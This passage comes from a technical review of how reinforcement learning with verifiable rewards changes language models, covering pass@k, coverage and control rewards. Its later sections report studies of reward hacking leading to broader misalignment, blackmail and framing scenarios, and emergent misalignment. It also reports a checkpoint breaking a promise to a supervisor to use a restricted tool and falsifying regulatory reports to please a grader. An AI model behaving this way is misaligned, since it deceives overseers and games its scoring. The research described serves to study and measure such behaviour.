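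The trained models did better than their base models with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. DAPO-32B and another trained model, Oat-Zero-7B, began almost 30 points ahead of their base models on the 2024 AIME, but the base models eventually passed them too. Of the 30 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

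Curves can cross like this when training makes a model reliable on some problems but unable to solve others that it used to solve occasionally. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average success on one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found that training changed Qwen2.5-7B's success rates on Minerva in a similar way, with more problems near 100%, fewer at 10% or 20%, and more at zero.

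When k is large, a model can also succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 hard problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that Qwen2.5-7B occasionally answered correctly without any reasoning, which left 18. Among these, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six hard problems (they excluded a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model for four of six.

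These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result, although the AIME counts are tiny. Judging whether reasoning is valid can also be difficult. One base-model solution that the researchers print as correct uses the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel to give the right final answer.

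Lucky guesses are less of a concern with programming problems, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. The same crossover appeared on these problems. Of 51 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, already instruction-tuned) solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

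The loss grew as training continued. In a separate run on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, 150 steps of GRPO raised single-attempt success on held-out problems from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.3%. After 450 steps, single-attempt success was 28.3% and pass@256 was 63.9%. In a comparison with GRPO at 150 steps, three of the other algorithms (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) had a pass@256 slightly above the base model's. The evidence is therefore stronger that base models can match trained ones given enough attempts than that reinforcement learning always narrows what a model can do.

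### Sorting problems into four groups

An average can stay the same while the problems behind it change. Wu and colleagues therefore compare the two models problem by problem, with the same number of attempts for each, and sort the problems into four groups:

- *preserved*, if both models solve the problem at least once
- *expanded*, if only the trained model does
- *shrunk*, if only the starting model does
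- *out of reach*, if neither does

They applied this to mathematics, logic puzzles, factual questions, science and code. Most of the starting models had already learned from the outputs of stronger reasoning models. They used between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per problem, except for OLMo 2, which had 256.

| Trained model | Preserved | Expanded | Shrunk | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
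| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Preservation is the most common outcome for every model, and losses outnumber gains. Some gains and losses would occur even if training had changed nothing. If a model has an even chance of solving a problem within the allotted attempts, two separate tests of the model will disagree about that problem half the time. Only an imbalance between gains and losses is therefore evidence that training had an effect. ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses are far too uneven to be due to chance, but 16 gains and 23 losses, or 83 gains and 104 losses, could easily be due to chance.

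Which group a problem belongs to can depend on the number of attempts. On a set of dice puzzles, ProRL's starting model solved none on its first attempt, 20% within 64 attempts and all of them within 8,192. ProRL solved all of them within 32. About 80% of the puzzles would therefore be in the expanded group if testing stopped at 64 attempts, but all of them would be in the preserved group at 8,192. Wu and colleagues count a graph-colouring task as expansion because ProRL was still ahead at 4,096 attempts. But the starting model's pass rate on it had risen from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096, so more attempts might have moved that task to the preserved group too.

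The program that checks the answers also affects the counts. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model often gave usable answers in a form the checker rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters. They rewrote the instructions and cleaned up the answers before scoring. Without these changes, some of the formatting the model learned from the reward would have looked like a new ability to solve problems.

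Lucky guesses have the opposite effect and exaggerate losses. With 8,192 attempts, a random guesser would get nearly every AIME problem right at least once. ProRL's final answers were much less varied than its starting model's, so it made fewer different guesses. It solved 25 of 30 AIME problems, against 28 for the starting model, and some of its losses may reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than less skill. Guessing is less of a concern for code, but an earlier version of ProRL still lost 21 LiveCodeBench problems while gaining 10.

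The exponential formula from the first section predicts no shrinkage. Under a right-or-wrong reward, it multiplies the probability of every correct output for a problem by the same factor of at least 1. Wu and colleagues prove that if this happens separately on every problem, pass@k cannot fall at any k. The losses must therefore come from real training departing from the formula. For instance, updates that help on one problem may hurt another, and a correct output that appears in no rollout gets no direct reinforcement.

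Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty did not prevent the losses. It left single-attempt success about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The trained model still trailed after they raised its temperature to match the base model's entropy, so reduced randomness does not fully explain the losses.

### Evidence that training can extend what a model does

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse pattern for agents that use a search tool. It introduces PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction with the tool. T matters because more attempts cannot always make up for fewer rounds in each. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first search for the film and then search for the director by name. An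 agent limited to one search would have to know or guess the rest.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that required two searches, with a reward for an exactly correct answer. They fine-tuned a second copy on expert demonstrations for the same questions. They then tested the original model and both trained copies on 100 mathematics problems without the tool, 100 comparison questions whose two searches were independent, and 100 bridge questions, in which the second search depended on the result of the first.

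On bridge questions, the starting model was slightly more accurate with one attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5% for the GRPO-trained model. The GRPO-trained model overtook it at about four attempts, and its lead then grew. With 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the starting model solved 77 questions and the GRPO-trained model solved 81. The GRPO-trained model solved five that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The model that had learned from demonstrations solved 73. On mathematics, the starting model and the GRPO-trained model each solved three problems that the other didn't.

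Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent abilities that the base model lacks at any number of attempts. Their data can't support that. The starting model could fail a question 64 times and still have a 4% success rate on it, in which case another 64 attempts would probably solve it. Five gains against one loss is also weak evidence, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The comparison questions had the same split, and combining the two sets gives ten gains and two losses, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

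Greater variety might explain part of the widening gap. In 64 attempts per question, the trained agent averaged 45.5 different search sequences and the starting model averaged 40.1. More variety can raise the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, even if it lowers the chance that any single attempt does. Sampling the starting model at a higher temperature would test this, and Zhai and colleagues name temperature sweeps as one of the most urgent follow-ups.

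The paper's explanation is that GRPO shifted probability towards strategies the starting model already used and added few new ones. Neither the starting model nor the trained one gained much from more than two searches, but the trained model was better at turning the same two-step searches into correct answers.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran a much more controlled experiment in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Nobody outside a few companies knows exactly what most language models were trained on, so the researchers pretrained their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic stories, in which the number of operations sets the difficulty. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. Separate GRPO runs then used problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20. A solution counted as correct only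 if every intermediate step matched the true one, which rules out lucky answers and cancelling errors.

On problems as hard as those in pretraining, GRPO improved success on the first attempt but never pass@128, whichever problems it trained on. This was partly because the base model's pass@128 was already close to its maximum. On harder problems, training on problems with 11–14 operations raised pass@128, with a reported gain of up to 42%. Pass@128 also improved on problems with 15–20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard for the base model did not bring the same benefit.

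In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining data that used a second kind of story, always in its simplest form, with two operations. At 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning on the second kind of story did not teach the model to solve problems of that kind. At 1%, the trained model could solve ones with up to 20 operations. The base model needed some experience with the basic parts of these problems, but it did not need to have seen long ones.

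### What reconciles the two sets of results

Much of the conflict disappears once we specify how many attempts "could do" allows. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and the reward adds 5 nats to the log-odds, as in the earlier examples. The success rate rises to about 0.15%. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one success goes from 1% to 78%, so the problem would probably count as expanded. Yet training only reweighted outputs that the base model could already produce. "Training only reweights" and "training solves new problems" can both describe the same run, because the first is about which outputs have non-zero probability and the second is about which appear within a realistic number of samples.

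The remaining differences depend on the task. Yue and colleagues mostly used standard mathematics and coding problems, which resemble much of the pretraining text. The base model's pass@256 on MATH-500 was already 96%, so training could raise it by at most 4 percentage points but could lower it by much more. Zhang and colleagues found gains in pass@128 only where pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard but still within the model's reach. Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation reasonably well. Outside mathematics, the starting model had left 38% of the problems unsolved, and newly solved problems made up 3.6% of ProRL-v2's successes. In mathematics, the starting model had left only 9% unsolved, and newly solved problems made up 0.7% of successes.

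*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues instead that the effect depends on timing. On this account, early training concentrates on answers the model already finds, which can narrow its range, while prolonged training explores more and can widen it. The checkpoints that Wu and colleagues examined do not follow that order. On the 2025 AIME and on Minerva, a small model trained with DAPO had gained more problems than it had lost at some intermediate checkpoints, but by step 300 it had lost more than it had gained. Their run may have been too short to reach the later phase. But ProRL, which was designed for prolonged training, also lost more than it gained, so timing alone is probably not a full explanation.

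How an algorithm uses the reward can also change pass@k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) trains models to maximise the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. The method builds on a score for how much an output improves on the best of K − 1 others. With a right-or-wrong reward, a correct answer improves on the others only when they are all wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(K−1), where p is the model's success rate on the problem. For K = 8, that is 93% if the model succeeds 1% of the time, but less than 1% if it succeeds half the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves.

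Takashiro and colleagues report that their method gets better results than GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. It also raised average pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 5.2% compared with an earlier method with the same goal. The same model and correctness checks can produce different coverage under another objective, so a fall in pass@k under GRPO is not a fixed property of the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning can also increase or reduce the number of problems a model solves, depending on the setup. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. On Minerva with 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning gained 28 problems and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34, although DAPO was more accurate on the first attempt. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, it was supervised fine-tuning that lost problems. It used only 200 demonstrations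 and cut the number of different search sequences per question from about 40 to about 15, so narrow demonstrations may explain the loss.

### Coverage as a predictor

If training can reinforce only what the model samples, the base model's probabilities should help predict how far training can go. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise with a quantity called the coverage profile. Let π₀ be the base model and π* a target distribution, such as one that produces only good answers. For a number N,

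Cov_N = the probability, over outputs y drawn from π*, that π*(y)/π₀(y) ≥ N

The coverage profile is the share of the target's outputs that are at least N times as likely under the target as under the base model, so a *lower* value means better coverage. The KL divergence in the previous section is the average logarithm of this ratio, whereas the coverage profile measures how often the ratio is very large.

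Cov_N has a simple connection with pass@k when the target is the filtered model, meaning the base model with its wrong answers removed. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, filtering multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1/p. This factor is the ratio used in Cov_N, so Cov_N is the share of problems on which p is at most 1/N. N attempts will often fail to solve these problems.

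Two invented base models show why the average log-ratio can mislead. Model A solves every problem in 2% of attempts. Model B solves 70% of the problems in half of its attempts, and the other 30% only once in 100,000 attempts. Their average log-ratios are nearly identical, at about 3.9 nats. Model B has the higher success rate on a single attempt, 35% against 2%, but its pass@256 is only 70%, against 99% for Model A. In GRPO with 64 rollouts per problem, about 73% of Model A's groups would contain a correct answer on any problem, so training would have something to reinforce on all of them. On Model B's hard problems, fewer than one group in 1,500 would contain a correct answer, so training would have almost nothing to reinforce there.

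Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. In this method, a model writes N answers and a scoring rule picks the best. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data kept falling during pretraining, while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its average prediction error may therefore pick a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

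Chen and colleagues note that the role of coverage is less well understood in reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, and that the coverage profile usually can't be measured because the target's probabilities are unknown. Pass@k on the training problems is a practical substitute, but it can underestimate what the model will learn, because the model changes during training and may later solve problems it couldn't at the start. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model almost never solved problems with 15–20 operations, yet practice on shorter ones made them solvable. Rewards for partial progress can also help a model learn behaviours that it almost never produces at first.

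### Why a capable base model does not make the reward idle

Pass@k measures the base model together with a perfect checker that finds a correct answer among the k outputs, so the score already depends on the information in the reward. Someone with 256 answers, of which two or three are right, cannot turn them into a 92% success rate without knowing which ones to keep. Training moves the checker's information into the model, so that its first answer is correct more often. A high pass@256 shows that the base model could already produce correct answers, but the reward may still have determined which of its outputs became typical.

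This is even clearer for behaviours that have no correct answer. The base model of the over-agreeable assistant agreed with 30% of false statements and disagreed with the rest. With 256 attempts, it would almost certainly agree at least once and disagree at least once. "The base model could already do it" would then be true whether the trained assistant agreed every time or never, so the test cannot explain either result.

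For such behaviours, the rate on a single attempt is more useful than pass@k. Researchers can estimate it for both models by sampling and classifying replies, as in the previous section. If refusals of harmless requests rise from 2% to 20%, for instance, the log-odds rise by about 2.5 nats, but pass@256 barely changes because it was already above 99%.

A classifier must then replace the program that checks answers, and its mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary replies, a behaviour that never occurs will have an apparent pass@256 of 92%. Reading the flagged replies by hand, as Yue and colleagues did with rare correct answers, guards against this. When estimating a rate, the researcher can also correct for the classifier's errors by measuring them on replies that people have labelled. If the classifier flags 3% of replies, detects 90% of real cases and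 wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true rate is about (3 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 2.2%.

The rates on individual prompts matter as well as the average. A base model that refuses 2% of harmless requests might refuse any request 2% of the time, or it might always refuse the same 2% of requests and never refuse the rest. In the first case, about 73% of GRPO groups with 64 rollouts would contain both a refusal and a compliant reply, so a reward could favour one over the other. In the second case, every group would be all refusals or all compliant replies, so a reward that scored only whether the model refused would produce no advantage and could not directly change the behaviour.

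Proving that a behaviour was too rare to appear in training and be rewarded is much harder than measuring the rate of a common one. If a run draws 160,000 rollouts, a behaviour that the base model shows once in 160,000 samples would be expected to appear about once, even if training did nothing to make it more common. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 480,000 samples from the base model, none of them showing the behaviour. Saving the rollouts from the run takes less compute, and it lets the researcher see when the behaviour first appeared and what score it earned.

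## What changes when the reward is removed, randomised or replaced?

Tests on the base model can show that a behaviour was possible before training, but not whether it would have become common under a different reward. To find that out, researchers retrain the same base model with another reward, keeping the prompts, algorithm and number of steps the same. Most replacement rewards keep some of the information in the original, so the result depends on which replacement they choose.

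### Types of control

| Control | What determines the score | What it shares with training on the full reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | There is no score | Only the base model |
| Constant reward | Nothing, since every output gets the same score | Prompts and sampling, but GRPO makes no update |
| Random reward | Chance | Prompts, sampling and updates |
| Format-only reward | The layout of the answer | Prompts, sampling, updates and pressure to present an answer properly |
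| Majority-vote reward | Agreement with the model's own most common answer | The same, plus much of the information about correctness |
| Reward for wrong answers | An incorrect answer | Prompts, sampling, updates and often pressure to give a definite answer |
| One incentive removed | The full reward minus one feature | Everything except that incentive |

Comparing a trained model with its base model measures the effect of everything that happened in training, whether or not the reward was responsible. The result also depends on the test prompt. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that, before any further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with its default prompt and 68.8% with a paragraph of Latin placeholder text in front of each question instead. Some of the improvement that looks like learning under the default prompt may therefore also be achievable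 with a meaningless change of prompt.

GRPO updates the model using differences in score, so a constant reward doesn't change the model unless training includes a KL penalty or other extra term. Shao and colleagues confirmed this in a run where every reward was 0. A constant reward is therefore a useful check on the software, because any change in the model must have another cause.

Random rewards change the model because outputs in the same group usually get different scores. Shao and colleagues gave each output a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. At a probability of 0.5, almost every group of 16 contains both scores. At 0.001, fewer than 2% of groups do, yet accuracy still rose after a slower start. Researchers disagree about why an uninformative reward should improve accuracy, but the prompts clearly matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training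 an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and reports that the outcome differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the strings.

Majority-vote rewards need no answer key, but they still contain a lot of information about correctness. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per training question from the untrained model and treated the most common one as correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in similar sampling from Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, frequent answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong. A majority-vote run is therefore a poor substitute for training without such information.

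The labels can also get worse if the model keeps updating them. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), accuracy rose at first under majority-vote labels and then fell rapidly, as the model reinforced its own mistakes and produced less accurate labels. Masking the wrong labels stabilised training. Shao and colleagues avoided this loop by fixing the labels before training began.

Shao and colleagues' reward for wrong answers is harder to interpret. They kept only the questions on which the majority answer was wrong, then rewarded responses that matched that answer. This changed the training questions as well as the reward, leaving only questions the model usually got wrong. They also suggest that many of the wrong labels are close to the truth, so a response needs mostly correct reasoning to match them. Labels that researchers believe to be wrong may even be right, so *Noisy Data is Destructive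 to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a second round of checking to confirm that they are wrong.

### Five rewards and ten models

Shao and colleagues used these controls to test how much RLVR depends on correct rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, using 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. The format-only reward went to any response with a non-empty answer in the box specified by the model's default prompt. The random reward went to each response with 50% probability. The table shows the results on MATH-500, where, before RLVR, the model scored 49.4% and wrote code in 65% of its answers.

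| Reward | Gain after 300 steps, in points | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers containing code after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 29.1 | 78.2% | 47% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 76.4% | 72% |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 73.6% | 86% |
| Random | 21.4 | 65.0% | 82% |
| Format only | 13.8 | 71.4% | 93% |

Every reward produced a large gain. With 500 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between ground truth and majority vote is too small to interpret. Whether the format-only or the random reward scores higher depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the format-only reward was well ahead. By step 300, the format-trained model had dropped back to about 63%, while the randomly rewarded model had reached about 71%.

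The researchers then repeated the experiment on nine more models. The full set of ten included four Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models from Meta and two OLMo 2 models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved under every reward, though random rewards took more than 100 steps to help and added only 4.9 points on AMC, a set of competition problems. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one.

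Outside the Qwen family, spurious rewards (those with little, no or negative relation to correctness) almost never helped. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points from ground-truth rewards, but no other reward produced a significant gain. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained only from informative rewards, by 7.4 and 7.2 points. Models already trained with reinforcement learning, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, improved very little under nearly any reward, even ground truth.

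Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the size of the effect depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, the ground-truth reward raised accuracy by 15.3 points, while the format-only, wrong-answer and random rewards each raised it by about 10. On the 2025 AIME, which was released after all ten models, the ground-truth reward did clearly better than the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The test has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues caution that differences below about 2 points may not be meaningful. They suspect that the newer questions are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining.

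*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports the idea that spurious rewards do much less on new problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, its accuracy rose steadily under correct rewards, but random and wrong-answer rewards left it unchanged or brought small, unstable gains. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of the dispute, concludes that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful. A comparison of rewards should therefore include test problems that the base model cannot have seen. Otherwise, the control may do well for reasons unrelated to the skill under study.

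### Did writing code cause the gains?

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that could explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under such different rewards. They found that it often answers questions by writing a Python program and then writing what the program would print, although nothing runs the code. They call this code reasoning and detected it by searching answers for the word "python".

Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without it. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Code use rose to around 90% within about 15 steps under most rewards. Under random rewards, it rose more slowly and peaked at 95.6%.

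The increase in code use can't explain the whole gain. If accuracy had not changed for answers with code or for answers without it, raising code use from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted overall accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 21.4 points under random rewards. The rest must come from higher accuracy in one or both groups. Perhaps the questions on which the model switched to code were unusually well suited to it, or training improved something else.

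The researchers also divided the test questions by whether the model used code before and after training. Averaged over the five rewards, 58.3% of the net gain came from questions on which the model switched to code. Another 21.4% came from questions it answered without code both times. For Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model that is less accurate with code, 93.9% of the gain came from questions on which it stopped using code. These figures show where accuracy improved, but other changes that happened alongside the switch may have caused the improvement.

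To test whether writing code causes the higher accuracy, Shao and colleagues changed how much code the models wrote. They first made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python", without any training. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 36.2% to 60.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. It fell by 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by more than 20 points for the two Llama models they tested this way. Code therefore helps the models that are good at it, and a large part of the improvement is possible without any reward.

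Next, they rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", correct or not. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. The two Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the prompt, while the other models gained little.

Shao and colleagues also added a ban on code to several rewards, so that an answer scored only if it met the original condition and contained no Python. The format-only reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that it had worked mainly by increasing code use. The wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500, though its gains shrank on harder tests, and ground-truth rewards also continued to help. Code use must therefore be only one of several ways to raise accuracy. Another is to reduce repetition, since penalising answers that repeated the same string more than ten times improved both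 Qwen2.5-Math models.

The ban on code added an incentive against using it, whereas the original rewards were not designed to favour code. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned model that used code in 98% of its answers and was bad at it, lost accuracy under the plain format-only and wrong-answer rewards but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, with the ban. This shows that even an otherwise uninformative reward can improve a model if it discourages a bad habit.

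Ground-truth training eventually reduced code use without a ban. After 150 steps, code use was 47%, below its starting level, and accuracy was the highest of the five runs. Shao and colleagues attribute the drop in code use to the model becoming better at solving problems in ordinary language. The random and ground-truth runs both improved accuracy but led to different ways of solving problems, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not have shown.

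### Replacing the reward for values

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used a replacement reward to study honesty, fairness and similar traits. They trained one OpenAI model entirely on a standard mixture of reinforcement learning data. For a second model, they replaced 5% of the mixture with difficult conversations in areas such as health, law and business, and rewarded responses that showed the desired traits. The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that were independent of the training data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher.

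That comparison changes both the conversations and the reward, so either could be responsible. The researchers therefore trained a third model on the same conversations about ethical difficulties, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. Compared with the standard model, it did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The conversations alone were apparently not enough to produce the improvement.

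The best estimate of the reward's effect would be the difference between the second and third models, reported with its uncertainty. Checking which of them differs significantly from the standard model is less reliable, because two similar effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The trait reward may also have been more informative, since it used criteria written for each conversation. The experiment therefore shows that this detailed reward outperformed a general one, but not how much of the gain came from the values it rewarded and how much from its detail.

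The model trained with the trait reward also refused more often than the standard model, at 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday conversations and 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment evaluations. Where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals do not explain most of the improvement. But a reward aimed at one kind of behaviour can change others, and researchers need to measure those too.

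Reversing the reward can also produce unwanted behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to compare models rewarded for correct responses with models rewarded for incorrect ones in narrow areas such as health. The models rewarded for incorrect responses became more misaligned as training continued, including outside the area they were trained in, a spread that researchers call emergent misalignment. It was stronger in models without earlier safety training, so the effect of reversing the reward depended on the starting model.

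Rewarding wrong answers had very different effects in the two studies. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model was rewarded for matching a particular mistake that it already tended to make, which it could do while trying to solve the problem. In the health experiment, the grader favoured incorrect advice in general, which gave the model an incentive to produce bad answers. Controls with the same name can create different incentives, so researchers need to specify exactly which outputs earn a reward.

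### Repairing the environment

A model can sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. To find out whether reward hacking causes other bad behaviour, they can fix the flaws and train the same model again on the same tasks, so that the exploits no longer raise its score.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) compared training on a flawed reward with training on a corrected one. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, on 103 programming problems whose scoring had known flaws, and gave it hints about those flaws in the prompt. The control used the same environment with the flaws patched. They ran each condition five times and scored the trained models on ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations in which another model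 probed for harmful behaviour, and two from scenarios in which the trained model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

Misalignment rose when models began exploiting the scoring, and runs where the model never learned to do so showed no such increase. Models trained in the repaired environment ended up less misaligned than those that had learned to exploit the scoring. This supports the view that the opportunity to earn rewards through exploits caused the wider misalignment, at least in this model and environment.

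Jose and Stastny also trained models with the flawed scoring left in place but told them during training that exploiting it was acceptable. These models still learned to exploit it, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to. Rewarding exploits was therefore not enough to produce the wider misalignment, which also depended on how the exploits were presented in training. Jose and Stastny think pretraining probably taught the model to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. If so, the reward was a cause, as the repaired-environment control indicates, but the link between cheating and blackmail came from the base model.

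A repaired environment must also leave the model a realistic way to earn rewards. If every honest attempt fails and every exploit is blocked, all outputs get the same score and GRPO makes no updates. The control would then amount to no training, and any difference between the original and repaired environments could come from the amount of training instead of the repaired flaws. Reporting how often the model earns a reward in each condition would reveal this problem.

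Researchers can also penalise the unwanted behaviour while leaving the opportunity for it in place. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes such an experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, training one version on the task reward alone and another with an added penalty for breaking stated rules. Some runs add the penalty from the start, and others add it after the model has learned to break the rules. The design counts a violation as profitable only if it earned more than the best possible rule-abiding attempt, which confirms that the reward favoured it. The comparison estimates the effect of *discouraging* the behaviour, which may be larger than the effect of no longer encouraging it, as it was for the over-agreeable assistant.

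### Changing what the model believes about the grader

The experiments above change the reward and retrain the model. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have developed a test that keeps the original training and changes what the finished model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

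Researchers instil beliefs about what the grader prefers by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as if a false claim were true. Stating the claim in a prompt would be less reliable, because the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents describe the grader's preference but avoid describing AI models that act on it, because the model might imitate them.

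Changing a single belief gave ambiguous results. If the documents claim that the grader prefers one style of code and the model adopts it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users want that style too. The researchers saw this kind of inference when they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favoured a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must agree with the law and adopted the style.

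The contrastive version puts two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style *f* and the developer prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The researchers then calculate

grader gap = rate of *f* in the first copy − rate of *f* in the second copy

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader, a negative gap means it tends to side with the developer, and a gap of zero means neither has more influence. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

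They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
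|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably by making honesty more prominent. The gap between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar change on a second task, in which the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

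These results show what the model's behaviour now depends on, but not where it came from. A model might learn through rewards to end every answer with a summary, and keep doing so whatever it believed about the grader. The grader gap would then be zero, even though the reward had caused the behaviour. Conversely, a base model trained on a lot of text about AI training might try to please an imagined grader before receiving any reward.

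Comparing checkpoints gives better evidence of where the behaviour comes from, because it shows that sensitivity to the grader grew during training. Højmark and colleagues also found that gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little across coding tests, so the late checkpoint was not simply better at using any planted belief. But every checkpoint came from the same run. Without a run that used a different reward, nobody can tell whether these particular rewards caused the increase or almost any long period of reinforcement learning would have. The results also apply only to the kinds of task tested, mostly programming.

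### What a difference between rewards identifies

For base model *b* and reward *r*, let M(*b*, *r*) be the average rate of a behaviour over repeated training runs. The difference

M(*b*, *r*₁) − M(*b*, *r*₀)

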